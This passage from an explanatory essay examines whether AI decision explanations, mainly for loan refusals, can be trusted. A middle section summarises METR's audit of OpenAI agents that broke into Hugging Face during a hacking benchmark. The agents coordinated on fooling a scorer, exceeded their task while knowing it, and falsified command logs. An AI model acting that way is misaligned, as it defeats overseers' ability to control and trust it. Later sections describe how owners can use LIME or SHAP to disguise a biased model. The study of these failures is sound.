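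The last difference was statistically clear. Lukassen and colleagues had altered the inputs so that winter weeks seemed to follow low consumption and summer weeks high consumption. The narratives described the resulting scores as if they made sense, and the judges accepted 85 per cent of the unreliable forecasts. If our applicant's debt ratio of 40 per cent were the clerk's typing error imagined earlier, a narrative about how heavily it counted against her would describe version 1 accurately but make the error look like a valid reason.

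One experiment included narratives that described a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. That is plausible, but the increase for the wrong narratives fell just short of statistical significance.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the models that wrote the narratives, also did the judging, and no human took part. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily swayed by fluent text, but they haven't tested this. The study is therefore a reason to test narratives on loan officers before relying on them, but it is weak evidence of how loan officers would behave.

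### An audit of agents' reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion.

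For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning trace. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens.

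At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn little from that sample about agents that stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

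Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search, classify and summarise them, and then checked selected passages themselves. They traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, to compare what an agent told the others with its reasoning at the time. The computing would have cost roughly $400,000 at OpenAI's prices.

Using Sol to read the transcripts created a problem, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the summary may have *overstated*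 the concern, since other agents had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

### How firmly the records establish a motive

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the required way. On METR's account, agents with impossible tasks worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The investigators could see the agents' belief in the reasoning traces, but needed information from OpenAI to learn that it was false.

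Sol labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
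| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When Sol chose one main motive for each agent, about 60 per cent were mainly after the scorer and about 30 per cent were after solutions or records. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. The cautious wording is justified because the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully and found the two leading motives hard to separate. Of the 100 agents, 97 had one of these labels and 89 had the other, so at least 86 had both. The labels are good evidence that the agents were trying to get a passing score, but much weaker evidence that the scorer mattered more to them than the solutions.

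The message board supports METR's reading without relying on the agents' private reasoning. In the day or so before the attack, most activity on the board was joint work on ways to fool the scorer. Work that the agents did and assigned to one another is harder to dismiss as an explanation made up to sound good.

METR has better evidence for its conclusion that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. Many wrote this in their reasoning, and one justified carrying on with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An admission of rule-breaking written before the act is fairly strong evidence, because a text meant to make the agent look good would probably leave it out.

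Findings that something was absent from the reasoning are weaker, because a trace can omit something that affected the outcome. Sol found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and very few signs of agents trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. But Sol is itself a model, and it tended to interpret the traces charitably. The results also depended on how strictly Sol applied a definition. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent.

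In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent succeeded in making the record show a different command from the one that actually ran. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look at it. Auditors would normally trust a log of actions more than a model's account of its reasons, but in these transcripts the agents had falsified the log.

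OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period METR investigated, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), only OpenAI's own report fully describes what happened before and after the attack. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't check its claims. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR took no payment apart from the free computing, and it stands by its conclusions.

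On the discussion forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that a report produced under these terms shouldn't be called independent. Another objected that using a model involved in the attack to read the evidence would fail catastrophically if the models were conspiring. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their first data proved inadequate.

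The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. The agreed questions left out training, so METR could address only part of this. It also couldn't run the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

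The investigators therefore couldn't do the equivalent of a planted-cue test on that model. If OpenAI still has the parameters, someone could give new agents the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated copy of the environment and tell half of them, truthfully, that no scorer will read their transcripts. If far fewer agents in that half tried to break into a simulated Hugging Face, that would be direct evidence that the belief about the scorer helped cause the attack.

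## Whether an approximate explanation from the system's owner can be trusted

METR depended on OpenAI for most of its evidence. A refused loan applicant is usually in a weaker position, because the lender that refused her also writes the explanation. That explanation may only approximate the model, and the lender may have reasons to prefer one approximation over another.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that builders should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main reason, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) quote in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, is that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

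Suppose the lender kept version 1 of the loan model secret and explained it with a one-line rule. This could be a "debt rule", that the model refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 35 per cent, or an "income rule", that it refuses anyone earning less than £35,000.

| Person | Version 1 | Debt rule | Income rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| A | refuse | refuse | refuse |
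| B | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| C | approve | approve | refuse |
| D | approve | refuse | approve |
| E | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each rule agrees with version 1 on five of the six people. The applicant can't see the version 1 column, so she can't tell how far to trust either rule.

Rudin's argument is stronger against explanations like these, which approximate the whole model, than against a narrow claim about one person. The statement "With an income of £35,000 you would have been approved" is incomplete, because it can't be used to predict what happens to anyone else, but it is true of version 1.

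Her recommendation to use readable models depends on whether good ones exist. According to Babic and Cohen, she is optimistic because when many models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is probably readable. For example, a model with three rules predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But a builder who accepts only readable models chooses from a smaller set, so the best of them can't beat the best model overall and may be worse. In an invented example with 150 law school applicants, Babic and Cohen's straight-line rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six.

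The gap may be larger for images or genetic data, which can involve millions of inputs that mean nothing individually. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even models described that way need explaining. Rudin's case is therefore strong for a lender with a short table of incomes and debts but much weaker for a hospital that reads X-rays.

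### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argue that they can still help its users. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the AI also highlighted the regions of the X-ray that had influenced its output. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the philosopher Andrés Páez, who observes that scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false.

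Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, explanations made people defer to a system more, or led them to make worse decisions than they would have without explanations. Hatherley and colleagues suggest having doctors make their own judgement before seeing the AI's, or showing them several explanations at once.

This defence works for a radiologist, who wants the right diagnosis, sees many cases and can compare the highlighted regions with the X-ray. The refused applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare the explanation with. If explanations improve average accuracy, that is a good reason to give them to loan officers, but the applicant still can't tell whether hers is true.

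### What someone needs in order to contest a decision

Zerilli is more directly concerned with people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified. He argues that an explanation often needs only to be brief and to let people predict the system's outputs reliably. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help. Similarly, when researchers found that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, that fact alone was enough to show that the basis for its classifications was bad.

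Prediction matters because it tests the explanation. If a reason really affected the output, changing it should change the output in the expected way. Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need more than prediction. For example, one model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone who didn't know about the treatment could have an accurate explanation of the model's output and still not know whether to act on it.

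The loan rules show a weakness in this standard, because a lender that chose the tests could make either rule look correct. Both rules are brief and predict version 1 fairly well. If the applicant lowers her debt ratio to 34 per cent, the debt rule predicts approval, and version 1 approves her with a score of 0.1. If she instead raises her income to £36,000, the income rule also correctly predicts approval. Each rule fails only when she changes the feature it leaves out. With an income of £36,000 and her old debt ratio, the debt rule still predicts a refusal, but version 1 approves her.

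Leonelli (2026) claims in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that post-hoc explanations "cannot support genuine contestability". To contest a decision, he argues, people must be able to examine the reasoning that produced it and identify the point they dispute. Someone who challenges an explanation from LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation made by a different system.

That claim is too strong in general, and Leonelli argues for it without testing it. If a clerk typed 40 per cent instead of 14, the applicant can win by showing that the lender used the wrong figure. Rerunning version 1 with the correct figure gives 3.0 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 2.1, an approval, and nobody has to explain how the model weighs debt. But if she thinks the lender counts debt too heavily, she needs to know the actual weight, and Leonelli is right that an approximation may give her the wrong one.

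Leonelli also concedes that Rudin's remedy no longer works everywhere, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. His alternative is to have the language model read the documents and pass the facts to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others. The network would do the reasoning, so an applicant for benefits could object to a particular link in it. However, a language model would still extract the facts and write up the result, and Leonelli says that translating between the two parts is an unsolved problem. The design also can't explain a decision that an ordinary language model has already made.

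### Whether any acceptable reason will do

Babic and Cohen compare a post-hoc explanation to one given by a court clerk. A prisoner asks why a judge denied her parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hadn't, so the clerk tells her this was the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk has no evidence that the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone granted parole had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on T-shirts would have fitted the decisions just as well.

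The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would object that people mainly want decisions that their community's rules can justify. On her view, a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know what caused its model's decision. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares the sentences. This reply seems decisive when the worry is discrimination. Hadfield's view is more plausible when the question is only whether a refusal was within the rules.

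Zerilli argues, as do Hatherley and colleagues, that it is unfair to demand more of machines than of people, whose stated reasons often fail to match how they decided. Babic and Cohen answer that we tolerate this in judges because judges can't reliably know their own motives, but a developer can build a model whose reasoning people can inspect. This answer works only where a good enough model of that kind is possible, so it applies more strongly to a lender than to a hospital that uses a neural network to analyze images.

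Babic and Cohen propose that builders use a readable model unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In some areas, such as criminal justice and organ allocation, they would accept a less accurate model if its reasons are visible.

### The owner's interest

Zerilli assumes that explanations are given in good faith, because machine learning systems "are not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". That may be true of a credit model, but the lender has motives of its own. If it tells an applicant that the model marked down her postcode, which in her city is a good guide to race, she may sue. The lender therefore has a reason to tell her instead that her income was too low, because she will then probably go away.

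Lenders also have commercial reasons to keep a model opaque. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts any proprietary model as a black box, so even version 1 would be one if the lender kept its three numbers secret. Babic and Cohen suggest that companies may like complex models partly because they are harder for competitors to copy. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that heavy investment in opaque models encourages companies to market post-hoc explanations as an alternative to readable models. These incentives are a reason not to rely on a lender's good faith, though they don't show that any particular lender is dishonest.

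### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender doesn't have to invent anything to mislead an applicant, because different methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Even a single method leaves room for choice. LIME looks for

the simple model g with the smallest value of (mismatch between g and the opaque model near this input) + (complexity of g)

Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone can't determine how to measure the mismatch or the complexity, or which simple models to consider. Someone also has to decide what counts as "near". Suppose an opaque model subtracts 2 points from anyone with a debt ratio above 35 per cent and otherwise ignores debt. For an applicant at 40 per cent, a version of LIME that tests ratios between 38 and 42 per cent will show that debt makes no difference, while one that tests ratios between 30 and 50 per cent will show that it matters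 a lot. Both results describe the model correctly over the range tested, and a lender that didn't want to discuss debt could report the first.

An owner who can generate more explanations can more easily find a convenient one. Suppose a lender tries ten combinations of explanation method and settings, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of leaving out an awkward feature. The chance that at least one leaves it out is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Real methods share assumptions, so their results aren't independent and the true figure would probably be lower.

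Equally accurate models can also have different reasons for the same refusal. If the lender had used either the debt rule or the income rule as its actual model, that model would have correctly predicted the outcomes of four of the five stored loans and refused the applicant. The debt rule would have refused her only because of her debts, and the income rule only because of her income. A lender may legitimately choose between such models before it starts using one, but if nobody can establish afterwards which model it used, it can choose again when the applicant complains.

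Applicants could sometimes catch a convenient explanation by comparing their decisions and the reasons they were given. If version 1's lender gave our applicant the debt rule, she would find that it doesn't fit the borrower in Case D, whom version 1 approves with the same debt ratio. But as Babic and Cohen note, people who receive automated decisions often have no way to find one another.

### Biased models with innocent-looking explanations

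Researchers have tested whether an owner could use an approximate explanation to make a biased model look fair. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by attributes such as race, and found that both methods could attribute the models' decisions to harmless features. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues produced simple rules that closely imitated an unfair model but appeared fairer than it was. These experiments show that an owner could deceive people this way, but they don't measure how often owners do.

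An explanation from the system's owner can predict the system's decisions accurately and still misstate what they were based on. Zerilli discusses a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading, but he thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. The same correlation could help an owner hide the use of race, because an explanation that cited criminal history could predict the scores of a model that used race.

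A lender can also produce an innocent-looking explanation by accident. Hatherley and colleagues cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that post-hoc methods may fail to reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern in its data. So if an auditor finds that an explanation left out the real reason, that doesn't show the lender meant to hide it.

Attribution scores can also be manipulated. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant in the joint training of a model could substantially inflate the score for its own contribution without reducing the model's accuracy.

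### Committing before the dispute

The simplest safeguard is to prevent the lender from choosing the model or the explanation method after a complaint. When the lender puts version 1 into use, it can give a regulator a hash of the model, the explanation program and every setting, including the range of inputs that counts as near. If the lender later produces a different model or program, the hash won't match. This takes very little work beyond keeping the files and repeating the step after each update.

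The lender's commitment to an explanation method doesn't show that the method is faithful. The lender may have tried ten methods and committed to the most flattering one, so it is better for a regulator to choose the method, or to require several and have the lender report all the results. A hash also can't show that the lender used the model it committed to when it refused this applicant. For that, the decision record has to identify the model version, and someone has to check that this version reproduces the recorded score.

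### Independent access

An auditor who can run the model can choose her own tests rather than rely on the lender's. To check the claim about £35,000, she needs only two runs of version 1. An income of £34,900 gives a score of −0.01 and a refusal, and £35,000 gives 0 and an approval. She can also change features that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the postcode.

Access through the lender's own website provides a weaker check on an explanation, because the lender controls the responses and could answer an auditor differently from an ordinary applicant. Babic and Cohen cite Le Merrer and Trédan, who argue that explanations can't provide accountability if people can reach the system only through the provider's network.

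The owner can avoid this problem by giving the auditor a copy of the model, but may hand over a substitute instead. The auditor can test the copy on past decisions. If a substitute gives a different answer in 5 per cent of cases, the chance that it matches 60 randomly chosen records is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the test would usually expose it. This works only if the auditor chooses the records herself and the records are protected against later changes. A substitute that always gives the same answers as the real model but computes them differently would still pass.

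An auditor with access to the system needs time, expertise and a secure place to work, and she will see trade secrets and other people's financial data. She also can't try every input, so she may miss discrimination that occurs only in rare combinations of circumstances.

### Planted tests with known answers

Neither a commitment nor access to the model shows whether the explanation method finds the real reasons for a decision. An auditor can test the method on models whose reasons she already knows. For example, she could add a rule to version 1 that subtracts 2 points for one postcode, then run the lender's explanation program on people who are refused only because of that rule. A good program should name the postcode. The randomization test is a cruder version of this test.

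The auditor needs to run many of these tests, because a program that hid the planted reason in 14 per cent of cases would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row. She also has to build planted models that resemble the real one, which is harder for a large network than for a formula. If the lender knows what the tests look like, it can prepare for them. A program that finds a crude postcode penalty may also miss a bias that the lender has deliberately disguised, so the tests are better at detecting a bad method than at establishing that the lender is honest.

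### Cryptographic proof

A lender may refuse to show its model to anyone. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets it convince others that it has carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved. For an explanation, this would work as follows:

1. When the lender starts using version 1, it publishes a commitment to the model and the explanation program. The commitment fixes both without revealing the model.
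2. When the applicant complains, the lender runs the program and sends her the explanation with a proof.
3. Using public software, she or her lawyer checks that the committed model refuses the application in question, and that the committed program produces exactly this explanation for it.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues developed a system of this kind for LIME in *ExpProof* (2025). Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation. Proving a LIME explanation can take much more still, because LIME runs the model on many altered inputs and the proof has to cover every run. The approach is therefore more practical for a small credit model than for a large language model.

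The proof guarantees only that the lender followed the committed procedure. If that procedure produces the debt rule for version 1, the lender can prove that the rule came from version 1, but the rule will still leave out income. The proof also can't show that 40 per cent was the applicant's true debt ratio, or that the lender trained the model fairly. Unless the lender produced a proof at the time of the refusal, a later proof doesn't show that the committed model made the original decision.

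For a model as small as version 1, a court could skip the cryptography and have an expert read the three numbers in confidence under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets. The expert would see that both income and debt counted, which she could not have learned from any proof about the debt rule.
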